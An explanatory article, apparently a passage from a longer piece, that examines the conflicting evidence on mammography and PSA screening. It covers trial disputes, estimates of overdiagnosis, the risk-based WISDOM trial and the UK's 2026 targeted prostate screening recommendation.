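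Defenders of the lists reply that the lists were never meant to compute an answer. Wilson and Jungner called their points "guides to planning case-finding" and hoped to provoke discussion, although *Screening criteria*, an article on newborn screening, notes that many commentators came to treat them with "almost biblical reverence". Sturdy and colleagues argue that evidence is necessary for a screening decision but cannot determine it. Two committees could agree on every number in the worked example and still disagree about the programme, because one thinks a month of worry matters more than the other does. A scoring system would not remove that disagreement, because whoever set the weights would already have decided it, probably without making the choice visible.

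This answer is good where countries differ in their values or in what their hospitals can provide, but poor where two committees read the same trials, reach opposite conclusions and do not explain why. As a partial remedy, Andermann and colleagues suggest that committees record the evidence, the trade-offs and their reasoning, so that outsiders can see where the committees disagree and reopen the decision when the facts change.

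The lists also don't fit some decisions, because they assume that the alternative to a programme is no screening. Often doctors already offer the test to anyone who asks, at any age and interval, with no guarantee of proper follow-up. Sturdy and colleagues point out that an organised programme may then reduce the harm, even if the test would not have justified a programme in the first place. A committee that rejects the programme because it fails the criteria may leave people worse off than if it had approved it.

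## Does mammography save lives, and how many women does it overdiagnose?

From 1963 to the 1990s, researchers in North America and Europe ran eight large randomised trials of mammography with about 600,000 women aged 39 to 74. In each trial, they invited one group to several rounds of screening, gave the other usual care, and counted breast cancer deaths in both. Specialists who have studied the same results for decades still disagree about how many lives mammography saves, and even more about how many women it overdiagnoses.

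### Why readers of the same trials disagree

In 2012 an independent British panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot pooled the trials and concluded that inviting women to screening cut deaths from breast cancer by 20%. *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* (2012), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the risk ratio as 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.89. The risk ratio is the risk of dying of breast cancer among women invited to screening divided by the risk among those not invited. The interval accounts for chance, but not for flaws in the trials.

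A year later, Gøtzsche and Jørgensen (2013), in *Screening for breast cancer with mammography*, pooled seven trials for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, and got almost the same figure, 0.81. But they did not trust it, because they doubted that randomisation had produced comparable groups in four of the trials. Those four, from New York, Stockholm, Gothenburg and two Swedish counties, gave a risk ratio of 0.75 after about 13 years. The three they trusted, from Canada, Malmö and the UK, gave 0.90 (0.79 to 1.02), a reduction that could be due to chance. They left out the eighth trial, from Edinburgh, where 53% of the invited women but 26% of those not invited belonged to the highest socioeconomic level.

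Their objections to the four trials are specific. In New York, the researchers excluded 853 women from the screened group because they had already had breast cancer, but only 336 from the comparison group, which probably left more women with earlier cancers in the second group. In Östergötland, one of the two counties in the Swedish Two-County trial, the investigators reported 24% fewer deaths from breast cancer, whereas an analysis based on the official register of deaths found 10% fewer. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen also point out that the largest benefits came from trials with long gaps between screens, few rounds or poor equipment. The New York researchers reported a 35% reduction in deaths although mammography alone had found only 15% of the cancers in the screened group. (The women there also had physical examinations.)

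In *A plea for more careful scholarship in reviewing evidence*, Duffy, Tabar and colleagues (2023) defend the Two-County trial, which some of them ran. They show that some of the supposed inconsistencies arose because one publication followed the women for four years longer than another and so counted more deaths. The trial randomised 45 districts instead of individual women, but analyses that allow for this still show a reduction of about 30% in breast cancer deaths. They reply that the register totals differ because the other Swedish analysts reclassified the causes of death and redrew the groups. This explains why the two results for Östergötland differ, but it doesn't establish which is right.

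A risk ratio of 0.90 with a confidence interval reaching 1.02 is also weak evidence against screening, because the interval includes the British panel's estimate of a 20% reduction. In their summary for the public, Gøtzsche and Jørgensen wrote that the most reliable studies showed no reduction in deaths from breast cancer, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. They assumed a 15% reduction when they calculated the effect of screening on individual women.

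The two sets of trials differ most for women over 50, with a risk ratio of 0.94 in the trusted trials and 0.70 in the others. The UK trial enrolled only women of about 40, so the trusted result for older women comes entirely from the Malmö and Canadian trials. The Canadian trial has been the most fiercely disputed.

### The Canadian trial

The Canadian National Breast Screening Study enrolled 89,835 women aged 40 to 59 from 1980 to 1985 and offered half mammograms every year for five years. In the comparison group, women in their 40s had one physical examination and then usual care. Those in their 50s had an examination every year, so for them the trial measured only what mammography adds to a yearly examination. The investigators found no reduction in breast cancer deaths, and still found none after 25 years, according to The ASCO Post's *No Mortality Benefit of Breast Cancer Mammography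 Screening in 25-Year Follow-up*.

Critics object that a nurse at the screening centre examined each woman's breasts before a coordinator entered her name on an open list, where each line was already assigned to one group or the other. A coordinator who knew that a woman had a lump could have made sure she got a mammogram. Among women in their 40s, the first examinations found 17 advanced cancers in the mammography group and 5 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand. The table that reports these cancers, *Frequency of selected events in the Canadian National Breast Screening Study*, also records 95 altered names on the lists for the mammography group and 65 for the other. Over the next seven years, 38 women in the mammography group died of breast cancer, compared with 28 in the other.

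Defenders of the trial reply in *Rational and Irrational Issues in Breast Cancer Screening* that the coordinators did not know the results of the examinations, and that nobody had a reason to cheat because every woman with an abnormal finding saw a surgeon who could order a mammogram anyway. In 1997 two reviewers, Bailar and MacMahon, checked the lists and concluded that any tampering was too rare to matter. The radiologist Appavoo (2022) objects in *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* that they looked at only 3 of the 15 centres and interviewed no staff. Appavoo also cites recent eyewitness accounts that some centres steered women with symptoms into the mammography group.

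The University of Toronto began an inquiry in 2022, and its panel found nothing that would change the results, according to Retraction Watch's *Panel upholds results of contested U Toronto mammography study*. Boutron and Jüni (2025), epidemiologists in Paris and Oxford, repeated the 1997 verdict that any subversion "could have had only a trivial effect on the study findings". But Martin Yaffe, an imaging scientist at the university, and his colleagues argue in Retraction Watch's *University of Toronto should take action on flawed breast screening study* (2025) that moving even a few women could turn a benefit into an apparent harm.

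The arithmetic supports Yaffe on the seven-year result in younger women. If coordinators had moved five women who later died into the screening group, the correct count would have been 33 deaths in each group. If they had moved ten, it would have been 28 deaths in the screening group and 38 in the control group. Nobody has shown that they moved that many. But a difference of ten deaths was already within the range of chance, so this result deserves little weight whether or not anyone tampered with the lists. The longer follow-up includes more deaths, so a few misplaced women would affect it less.

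The dispute over the Canadian trial matters less to the overall answer than its bitterness suggests, because the pooled risk ratio of 0.81 already includes that trial at full weight. Only readers who reject the other four trials rely heavily on it.

### How many deaths does screening prevent?

Few women die of breast cancer in any ten-year period, so a reduction of 15 or 20% prevents few deaths relative to the number of women screened. Bennett, Shaver and colleagues (2024), in *Screening for breast cancer*, reviewed the evidence for Canada's task force on preventive care and put the reduction in the trials at 15%. The table gives their estimates of how many breast cancer deaths screening prevents over ten years. The last column, calculated from the trial estimates, is the number of women who must be invited to screening to prevent one death in that time, known as the number needed to invite.

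| Age | Deaths prevented per 1,000 women (trials) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 women (observational studies) | Number needed to invite (trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 0.27 | 0.79–0.94 | 3,700 |
| 50–59 | 0.50 | 1.45–1.72 | 2,000 |
| 60–69 | 0.65 | 1.89–2.24 | 1,540 |
| 70–74 | 0.92 | 2.68–3.17 | 1,090 |

The benefit grows with age because older women are more likely to die of breast cancer, but the figure for women over 70 is uncertain. *Extending the Age Range in Mammography Screening* reports only 33,268 women in the trials who were 70 or older or turned 70 during the screening period, compared with 394,080 who joined before they were 50.

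The observational estimates are about three times as high as those from the trials. Part of the gap may arise because women who attend screening tend to be healthier than women who don't. But the trials also count invited women who never came as part of the screening group, and in several trials between 13% and 26% of the comparison group had mammograms elsewhere. The benefit to women who attend is therefore probably higher than the trial figure, though the observational studies are too inconsistent to show by how much. Bennett and colleagues found reductions of 29% to 62% in such studies, whereas Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues (2015), in *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, cite pooled estimates of 13% to 17%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, examined 28 systematic reviews and found pooled results ranging from a 49% reduction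 in deaths to a 4% increase. They judged only five of the reviews to be at low risk of bias.

The period chosen makes an even bigger difference. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen estimate that inviting 1,000 women for ten years prevents 0.5 deaths from breast cancer. The British panel estimated that inviting 1,000 women from the age of 50 for 20 years prevents 4.3, almost nine times as many. Their relative reductions, 15% and 20%, explain little of this gap. Most of it comes from the number of deaths expected without screening, which works out at about 3 per 1,000 women in the first calculation and about 21 in the second. Screening a woman in her 50s may prevent a death in her late 60s or 70s, which a ten-year count misses. The panel's period is the better guide for a woman deciding whether to join a programme that will invite her for two decades.

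### Why do estimates of overdiagnosis differ so much?

Published estimates of overdiagnosis range from 0 to 54% (Freitas-Junior, Rocha and colleagues, 2025, *Mammographic screening*). As in the Mayo trial of chest X-rays, researchers estimate overdiagnosis from the surplus of cancers among screened people, but they can count that surplus in several ways. An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

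Suppose there are two similar groups of 10,000 women, and only the first is invited to screening for 20 years. In that time, doctors diagnose 800 cancers in the invited group, 500 of them through mammograms, and 600 in the other group. Screening finds some cancers earlier, so the second group should start to catch up once screening stops. Over the next ten years, with no screening in either group, doctors diagnose another 300 cancers in the first group and 400 in the second, bringing the totals to 1,100 and 1,000. The difference has fallen from 200 cases to 100, so 100 of the extra cases were only diagnosed early and the remaining 100 were overdiagnosed.

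Some of the extra cases are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Mammograms find many more of these lesions than symptoms do. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen report that fewer than half would become invasive, but surgeons generally remove them. Suppose that 150 of the 1,100 cases are DCIS, including 60 of the 100 overdiagnosed ones. A researcher could then publish any of these figures:

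| Method | Calculation | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases when screening stops, as a share of cancers in the uninvited group | 200 ÷ 600 | 33% |
| Extra cases ten years later, as a share of cancers found by mammogram | 100 ÷ 500 | 20% |
| The same, as a share of all cancers in invited women during the screening years | 100 ÷ 800 | 13% |
| The same, as a share of all cancers in invited women over 30 years | 100 ÷ 1,100 | 9% |
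| The same, leaving out DCIS | 40 ÷ 950 | 4% |

Only the first figure is wrong, because it counts early diagnosis as overdiagnosis. The others measure different things. A woman whose mammogram has just found a cancer needs the 20% figure, whereas a health service might prefer the count of 100 per 10,000 women invited.

A trial in Mumbai shows that counting cancers too early can exaggerate overdiagnosis. Health workers screened women by physical examination, without mammograms. When screening ended, the screened group had 198 cancers and the other group had 151, a 31% excess that looked like overdiagnosis. *Effect of screening by clinical breast examination on breast cancer incidence* reports that after a median of 18 years the totals were 640 and 655, so the excess had disappeared. This does not show that mammography is free of overdiagnosis, because physical examination misses the tiny tumours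 and DCIS that X-rays detect.

Waiting longer helps only if the comparison group stays unscreened. In most of the mammography trials, the researchers eventually invited that group for screening too. Some of its cancers were then overdiagnosed as well, which hid part of the surplus in the screened group. Researchers who cannot wait may estimate the lead time and subtract the cases it accounts for. If they overestimate the lead time, they also subtract some overdiagnosed cases.

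At the low end, Bennett and colleagues cite a non-randomised study that followed women for 13 years and found only 0.34 extra cancers, including DCIS, per 1,000 women aged 50 to 69. The long follow-up is a strength, but without randomisation the groups may already have had different risks of cancer. In the trials, the same review found 1.93 extra cancers per 1,000 women in their 50s. When the reviewers excluded trials at high risk of bias, the figure rose to 3.95.

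The British panel's estimate is in the middle. The panel used three trials whose comparison groups were never invited to screening, and concluded that 19% of the cancers diagnosed in invited women during the screening years were overdiagnosed, or about 13 per 1,000 women over 20 years. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen consider this too low, because some women in the comparison groups had mammograms anyway. They put overdiagnosis in the trials at about 30% of the number of cancers expected without screening. But they rely mainly on follow-up that averaged seven years in Canada and nine in Malmö, which left little time for the cancers that screening finds early to appear in the comparison groups. The Canadian figures may also be too high because, according to *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, nurses could feel 10 to 13% more cancers in the mammography group at the start, although that difference could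 be due to chance.

Jørgensen and Gøtzsche reported a high estimate in 2009, of 52%, or 35% without DCIS. They compared cancer rates in countries with screening programmes with the rates expected from earlier trends, and allowed for any later fall among women too old for screening. Such projections can easily go wrong, because hormone treatment for the menopause and other changes were also raising cancer rates. They also used a different denominator from the panel's. If screening adds 52 cancers to every 100 expected, then 52 of the 152 diagnosed, or 34%, are overdiagnosed. Cochrane Denmark's *New study finds breast cancer screening leads to substantial overdiagnosis* reports a similar figure, one in three, for Danish women. On a similar denominator, then, the disagreement is between about 19% and 34%.

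The panel's estimate is the most trustworthy of the three because it is based on randomised groups, while the other two rely on constructed comparisons. But it comes from only three old trials, and today's equipment may detect a different amount of harmless disease than the equipment used then.

The extra diagnoses led to extra surgery. In the trials that Gøtzsche and Jørgensen trusted, women invited to screening had 31% more breast operations than women who were not invited, including 20% more mastectomies. Freitas-Junior and colleagues list a reduction in mastectomies as a benefit of screening. Both can be true, because finding many small cancers lowers the share of breast cancer patients who have a mastectomy even while the total number of mastectomies rises.

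### Does better treatment leave less for screening to do?

Treatment has improved greatly since most of the trials began. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen cite evidence that some combinations of chemotherapy cut deaths from breast cancer by about a third, largely regardless of the type of tumour, and that drugs can help even after a cancer has spread. Doctors can therefore save some women who would once have survived only if their cancer was found early. If better treatment prevented a third of the deaths in the British panel's calculation, the same 20% reduction from screening would prevent 2.9 deaths per 1,000 women instead of 4.3. The 20% could also shrink if new drugs work best on advanced cancers, or grow if they work best on early ones.

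Death rates partly support this argument. Between 1989 and 2005, deaths from breast cancer fell by 37% among European women under 50, whom few programmes invited for screening, and by 21% among women aged 50 to 69. For 17 years, Denmark offered screening to only a fifth of its population. Breast cancer deaths among women of screening age fell by 1% a year in the screened areas and 2% a year elsewhere. These comparisons do not rule out a modest benefit, because death rates after a programme begins include deaths among women whose cancers were found before it.

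The British panel considered the age of the trials but kept its estimate of 20%, noting that the more reliable recent observational studies generally found larger benefits, though those findings may be biased. Changes in the stage of cancer at diagnosis offer a more direct test. Drugs don't affect how advanced a cancer is when doctors find it, so a successful screening programme should reduce the number of women first diagnosed with advanced disease. American figures are discouraging because, over three decades, early-stage diagnoses rose from 112 to 234 per 100,000 women a year, while late-stage diagnoses fell only from 102 to 94.

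More recent European evidence is more favourable to screening. Cardoso, Ola and colleagues (2025), in *Breast cancer incidence, by stage at diagnosis, and mortality*, analysed over 3 million patients in 21 countries from 1978 to 2019. After programmes began, the rate of stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant organs, fell or held steady in most countries, and the steepest fall was about 6% a year. Deaths fell by up to 3.3% a year in the decade after screening started. But in some countries that started late, deaths had already been falling by up to 2.5% a year before screening began.

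Cardoso and colleagues reasonably credit both screening and treatment, but they cannot tell from their data how much each contributed. Women may also be going to the doctor sooner. In Denmark, the average tumour size at diagnosis fell from 33 to 24 millimetres in the decade before screening began.

### Who should have mammograms, and how often?

In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that women start screening at 40. Canada's task force had advised against routine screening from that age in 2011 and 2018, and Australia, Norway and Denmark start at 50. Bennett and colleagues searched up to July 2023 for new trials comparing screening with no screening and found none, so no such trial explains the American decision. On their trial figures, screening women in their 40s overdiagnoses about seven for every death it prevents over ten years. If the observational estimates of deaths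 prevented are right, the number is closer to two. The case for starting at 40 therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts non-randomised studies.

An alternative is to set the schedule by each woman's risk instead of her age alone. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* (Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, December 2025) reports the first results of the American WISDOM trial, which randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to either yearly mammograms or a schedule based on genetic tests, breast density and other risk factors. Under the risk-based schedule, the 2% of women at highest risk were to have a scan every six months, alternating between mammograms and magnetic resonance imaging. The next 8% were to have yearly mammograms, and most women were to have one every two years. The 27% at lowest risk, all under 50, were to delay screening.

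The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the risk-based schedule would let more cancers reach stage IIB or beyond. After a median of 5.1 years, there were 21 such cancers in the risk-based group and 31 in the yearly group, or 30 and 48 per 100,000 women a year. The difference could be due to chance. Fernandez (2025) announced the results in *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* and wrote that the approach can lower the chance of more advanced cancers. That claim goes further than the trial, from which Esserman and colleagues conclude only that the risk-based schedule was no worse than yearly screening.

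That conclusion would have held under a much stricter margin than the one the researchers set. They had agreed in advance to accept up to 50 extra advanced cancers per 100,000 women a year, which would have roughly doubled the rate in the yearly group, but the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than about 4.

The bigger problem is that many women did not follow their assigned schedules. Depending on the year and risk group, 45 to 60% followed them early in the trial and only 20 to 30% later. Low-risk women had mammograms they were supposed to skip, and women in the yearly group missed some of theirs, so the risk-based group had only 8% fewer mammograms. Groups that receive similar screening will tend to have similar results, even if one schedule is worse. The trial's other main aim was to reduce biopsies, but the risk-based group had 1,029 and the yearly group had 943.

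Cancer stage is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, and WISDOM has not shown how either schedule affects deaths. It also cannot show whether mammography saves lives, because both groups were offered it. MyPeBS, a European trial of risk-based screening, is due to report in 2027. A much larger British trial, designed for 3 million women, invites some women aged 47 to 49 and 71 to 73 for screening but not others. Its organisers expected it to run until the end of 2026, and it should provide more evidence on the ages where evidence is weakest.

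### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that mammography overdiagnoses some women and that doctors cannot tell which ones. Duffy and colleagues, among screening's firmest defenders, list overdiagnosis as a risk but think the benefits outweigh it. The two sides' estimates of the reduction in breast cancer deaths are closer than their arguments suggest. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, who doubt that screening still achieves much, used a 15% reduction in their calculations, the same figure that Bennett and colleagues took from the trials. Even by the British panel's more favourable estimate, screening prevents a breast cancer death in fewer than 1% of the women invited. Both the panel and its Cochrane critics want women to learn about the harms before they decide whether to be screened.

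The panel recommended that the programmes continue, and estimated that screening overdiagnoses three women for every death it prevents. Gøtzsche and Jørgensen put the ratio at ten to one and called for a reassessment of screening at every age. Leaving false alarms aside, a woman who would accept up to five needless cancer treatments to prevent one death should choose screening if the panel's estimate is right, but not if the ratio is ten to one.

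## Why is the PSA test for prostate cancer still disputed after thirty years?

Unlike mammography specialists, who disagree about which trials to trust, most people on both sides of the dispute over the PSA test for prostate cancer accept the same large European trial. After 23 years, its investigators found about two fewer prostate cancer deaths and 27 more diagnoses per 1,000 men invited to screening, according to Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*. The two sides disagree about whether preventing two deaths justifies the harm from the extra diagnoses, and about how much newer scans and more cautious treatment have reduced that harm.

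### What the test measures

The PSA test measures the blood level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that the prostate gland makes. Both healthy and cancerous prostate cells make PSA, so an infection, recent ejaculation or harmless enlargement of the gland can also raise the level. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026), about 75% of people with a raised level do not have prostate cancer, while 10 to 25% of men who do have it show a normal level. The committee also gives the test a "false-positive rate" of 67 to 91%. This is the share of positive results that are wrong, so the share that are right, called the positive predictive value, is 9 to 33%. The rate is easy to misread as the share of healthy men who test positive, but most healthy men test negative.

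A raised PSA level also doesn't show how dangerous a cancer is. Slow-growing and aggressive tumours both release PSA, and a man with a large but healthy prostate can have a higher level than a man with a small, aggressive tumour. Doctors learn more from a biopsy, because pathologists grade the cancer cells from 1, the least aggressive, to 5. But some high-grade cancers never progress to severe disease, as the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) acknowledges.

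Harmless prostate cancer is common. The committee cites estimates that 29% of men in their 60s and almost 50% of men over 80 have an undetected prostate cancer. Yet American men have only about a 2.5% lifetime risk of dying of the disease, and half of those deaths come after 80, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Prostate Cancer*. A doctor who investigates every raised PSA level will therefore find many cancers that would never have caused trouble.

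### Testing before the trials

American regulators approved the PSA test in 1986 for monitoring men who already had prostate cancer. Doctors soon began giving it to healthy men too, and American diagnoses rose steeply in the early 1990s. The European trial did not start until 1993, and its investigators first reported death rates in 2009. By then, American doctors had routinely tested healthy men for well over a decade.

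The early enthusiasm also weakened the main American trial, known as PLCO. Its investigators offered one group yearly PSA tests, left the other to usual care, and found no reduction in prostate cancer deaths. But most men in the comparison group had PSA tests from their own doctors. Like the Mayo trial of chest X-rays, PLCO therefore compared more testing with less, so its result is weak evidence about whether PSA testing is better than none.

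### What the European trial found

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) is the best evidence that PSA screening prevents deaths. Its main analysis covers 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries. Researchers invited only half of them to have repeated PSA tests. In the reports at 9, 11, 13 and 16 years, prostate cancer deaths were about 20% lower in the screening group. The final report, *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and Mansson, 2025), found a 13% reduction after a median of 23 years, with a confidence interval of 5 to 20%.

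| | 16 years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in prostate cancer deaths | about 20% | 13% |
| Men invited per death prevented | 628 | 456 |
| Extra diagnoses per death prevented | 18 | 12 |
| Excess of cancers in the screening group | 41% | 30% |

The 41% figure comes from Prostate Cancer UK's *Evidence review of prostate cancer overdiagnosis in the MRI era* (2025), and the other figures in the last three rows come from Roobol and colleagues. The percentage reduction shrank while the number of deaths prevented grew, because many more men in both groups had died of prostate cancer by 23 years, 1.4% of those invited to screening and 1.6% of the others. Screening probably could not have prevented some of the later deaths, because those cancers developed after it stopped.

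Prostate cancer grows so slowly that the early reports made PSA screening look worse than it was. They missed later benefits and counted cancers that screening had only found earlier as extra diagnoses. That excess shrank as more cancers were diagnosed in the comparison group. The result is still imprecise, since the margin of error for the number of men who must be invited to screening to prevent one death runs from 306 to 943.

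A British trial called CAP tested a much lighter programme, a single invitation to one PSA test. After 15 years, 0.69% of the invited men had died of prostate cancer, compared with 0.78% of those not invited, according to the medical reference site GPnotebook. That is about one death prevented per 1,100 men invited. But only 36% of the invited men had the test. If they account for the whole difference, the test prevented about 2.5 deaths per 1,000 men tested, similar to the ERSPC result. This is a rough calculation from a small difference, but it suggests that CAP looks discouraging partly because so few of the invited men were tested.

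Cochrane's 2013 review concluded that screening did not significantly reduce prostate cancer deaths. Its May 2026 review, *Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test for prostate cancer screening* (Franco, Hwang and Jung, 2026), concluded that screening probably prevents about two such deaths per 1,000 men and may lead to 35% fewer diagnoses of cancer that has already spread to other parts of the body. Cochrane's *Screening modestly reduces prostate cancer deaths* attributes the change mostly to longer follow-up. However, the new verdict is not independent support for ERSPC, because the reviewers took their main estimate from that trial alone after considering the risk of bias in the others.

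Franco and colleagues had to decide how large an effect must be to matter, and they chose a threshold of one prostate cancer death per 1,000 men. They admit that their conclusions depend heavily on such choices. Someone who set the threshold at five per 1,000 would describe the same result as little or no effect.

### Does treating these cancers save lives?

Screening can prevent deaths only if treating a cancer early works better than treating it late. The British ProtecT trial investigated this in men whose cancer was found through PSA testing and had not spread. Researchers randomly assigned them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, in which doctors check the cancer regularly and offer treatment if it seems to be progressing.

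After 15 years, about 3% of the monitored men had died of prostate cancer, and the small differences between this group and the other two could have been due to chance. Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, writes that trials of this kind show no mortality benefit from immediate surgery or radiotherapy. However, the cancer spread to other parts of the body in about 9% of the monitored men, compared with about 5% of those assigned to treatment.

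Treatment often caused lasting damage. The UK National Screening Committee quotes figures showing that six months after surgery, 66% of men have moderate or severe erection problems and 19% have moderate to severe incontinence. After radiotherapy, 48% have erection problems and 6% have incontinence. Five years after treatment in the ProtecT trial, about half of the men who had surgery still had erection problems, and almost 20% were leaking urine. Among men who had radiotherapy, almost 40% had erection problems and about 5% had bowel problems. Treatment did not cause all of these problems, because sexual and urinary function also decline with age. Harm should be measured as the difference between treated and untreated men, which is smaller than these figures.

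Screening reduced deaths in ERSPC, although treatment made little difference to survival in ProtecT. The two results are compatible if screening mainly helps the minority of men with aggressive cancers, who were rare in ProtecT, or if it mainly prevents deaths more than 15 years after diagnosis. In either case, most men with a low-grade cancer have little to gain from immediate surgery.

### Better follow-up with the same blood test

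Doctors have responded by treating fewer of these men straight away. They can instead offer active surveillance, a more intensive version of ProtecT's monitoring. British guidance calls for a PSA test every three to four months in the first year, a physical examination at 12 months and an MRI scan at 12 to 18 months. After the first year, men have a PSA test every six months and an examination every year. The charity Prostate Cancer Research (2026) reports that the share of British men with low-risk cancer who had surgery or radiotherapy fell from 16% in 2018–19 to 7% in the most recent audit.

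Those figures are encouraging, but they don't show how many men will avoid treatment for life. In ProtecT, 61% of the monitored men had switched to surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years. Some switched because their cancer was progressing, and others because they were anxious or their doctor advised it. Surveillance prevents some unnecessary treatment and postpones the rest, although a delay still gives men more years without side effects.

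MRI has changed how doctors decide which men need a biopsy. They used to send men straight from a raised PSA level to a biopsy. In the Gothenburg 2 trial, which involves about 37,000 Swedish men, they scan the prostate first and take a biopsy only if the scan looks suspicious. The UK National Screening Committee used the trial to estimate that if 1,000 men aged 50 to 60 went through several rounds of screening, about 100 would have a raised PSA level, 34 of them would have a biopsy, and 28 would turn out to have cancer.

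Two thirds of the men with a raised level therefore avoid a biopsy. The predictive value of the PSA result alone is still about 28%, but 82% of the men who go on to a biopsy have cancer. In the earlier formula, MRI reduces the average harm of a false alarm. It may also reduce overdiagnosis, because some of the men who skip the biopsy have small, harmless cancers that then go undetected, though others may have dangerous ones. Gothenburg 2 has reported only four years of results, too few to show whether screening with MRI prevents as many deaths as the older approach did.

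### Official advice in the United States

In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against PSA screening for men of any age, after several trials failed to show that it reduced deaths. A 2017 draft partly reversed this advice by encouraging doctors to discuss the benefits and harms with men aged 55 to 69 (Mathur, 2017, *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*). In the final version, published in 2018 and summarised in *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, the Task Force left the decision to each man in that age group and told clinicians not to screen those who express no preference for it. It still advised against screening from the age of 70.

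Lin notes that only limited new data supported the change. But the later version is easier to defend, because well-informed men can reasonably disagree about whether a small chance of avoiding death is worth a larger chance of incontinence or impotence. However, it relies on millions of separate conversations between doctors and patients, and nobody controls how often men are tested or makes sure they stop when they are too old to benefit.

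### The British decision of 2026

In Britain, a man without symptoms can ask his family doctor for a PSA test, usually from the age of 50. The UK National Screening Committee considered whether the health service should also invite men to have one. In November 2025 it proposed inviting only men with harmful variants of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 genes, which can raise the risk of several cancers. A public consultation drew 974 responses, of which 834 opposed the proposal, many of them from patients and their families.

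The final recommendation, published in May 2026, is even narrower, supporting a PSA test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful BRCA2 variant and a family history of breast, ovarian, pancreatic or prostate cancer. These men tend to develop more aggressive cancers at a younger age, so early treatment is more likely to help them. The committee dropped BRCA1 because newer research did not consistently link it to a higher risk of aggressive prostate cancer. The government accepted the advice for England in June and expects to begin screening in 2027, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026).

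For all other men, the committee relied on a computer model built by researchers in Sheffield. They simulated the course of prostate cancer under dozens of screening schedules, with an MRI scan before any biopsy, and compared each schedule with current care. In the version released for consultation, repeated screening of all men overdiagnosed 44 to 58% of the cancers it found. For men with a family history, the range was 46 to 63%. The committee concluded that screening either group would probably do more harm than good.

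The UK National Screening Committee did not reach that conclusion about Black men, whose lifetime risk of prostate cancer may be as high as one in four, compared with one in eight for white men. Testing them every four years from age 50 to 62 was one of the schedules with the least uncertain balance of benefit and harm. The committee's November draft, *Screening for prostate cancer*, reports that modellers expected this schedule to find 571 more cancers and prevent 7 to 11 deaths over 15 years. That is at least 52 extra diagnoses per death prevented, though the ERSPC results suggest that this number would fall with longer follow-up. The trials included too few Black men to show whether screening helps them, and the committee said that it did not know.

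The committee also published an estimate for the general public. Of the 28 men diagnosed per 1,000 screened, up to 20 would be overdiagnosed and 12 would be treated unnecessarily. Screening would save up to two lives.

### The case against the decision

The most detailed criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to final recommendation from the UK National Screening Committee* came from Adam Brentnall, a biostatistician who belongs to one of the committee's advisory groups and works on a new screening trial. He had seen only the draft model. Its predictions did not match the real numbers of prostate cancer cases and deaths at different ages, and he thought it greatly exaggerated overdiagnosis. For a single test, the draft estimated that 28% of the cancers found at age 50 and 82% of those found at age 70 were overdiagnosed. A recent analysis of the CAP trial points to much lower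 figures, although it also found a sharp rise with age, according to *Risk of prostate cancer overdiagnosis from PSA screening doubles after age 70* (Canter, 2026).

The public estimate is open to the same criticism. Its overdiagnosis rate of 71% (20 out of 28) is well above the model's own range for repeated screening and rests partly on clinicians' judgement. The estimate of lives saved is probably too low, because it assumes that all 1,000 men have the test but uses death rates from trials in which many invited men did not. Even so, its ratio of ten overdiagnosed men per life saved is close to the 12 extra diagnoses per death prevented in ERSPC. Critics who argue that the balance is now much better have to rely on MRI, whose effect on deaths is not yet known.

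When the modellers adjusted the model to fit real death rates better, screening looked less worthwhile because there were fewer deaths to prevent. The model may also understate some harms. It measures quality of life with a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, but has no questions directly about incontinence or impotence, the two harms the committee stresses most.

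Brentnall's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the modellers treated organised screening as an addition to the testing men already arrange through their doctors. A critique by health economists at York, published by Prostate Cancer Research (2026), makes the same objection. An organised programme could replace much of that testing. It might cause less overdiagnosis than Britain has now if it invited men in their 50s, when overdiagnosis is lower, and stopped offering tests to older men without symptoms. The committee replied that nobody knows how much testing men arrange this way, and that in Lithuania, which has a national programme, such testing rose in some age groups and periods and fell in others. That is a good reason to be uncertain about a programme's effect, but replacing the present system could still do more good than keeping it.

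The committee's wording is also stronger than one of its main tests supports. The modellers valued each additional year of full health at £20,000 and subtracted the cost of screening. A programme can fail that test because it costs too much, even if it improves health overall, so failing does not by itself show that screening would do more harm than good.

Some specialists accept the restriction to men at high genetic risk but dispute the details. Ros Eeles, who led an international study of such men, argues for yearly tests from age 40 to 69 and says that stopping at 61 would miss 42% of the prostate cancers in men with BRCA2 variants. But that figure does not show how many of the missed cancers would have been worth finding.

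### The trial that could change the advice

A British trial called TRANSFORM, launched in November 2025, should address several of these gaps. Its researchers plan to recruit hundreds of thousands of men. They plan to first compare ways of finding dangerous cancers, including PSA tests, fast MRI scans and genetic risk scores, and then measure whether screening with the best method does more good than harm. At least one in ten of the men they invite will be Black.

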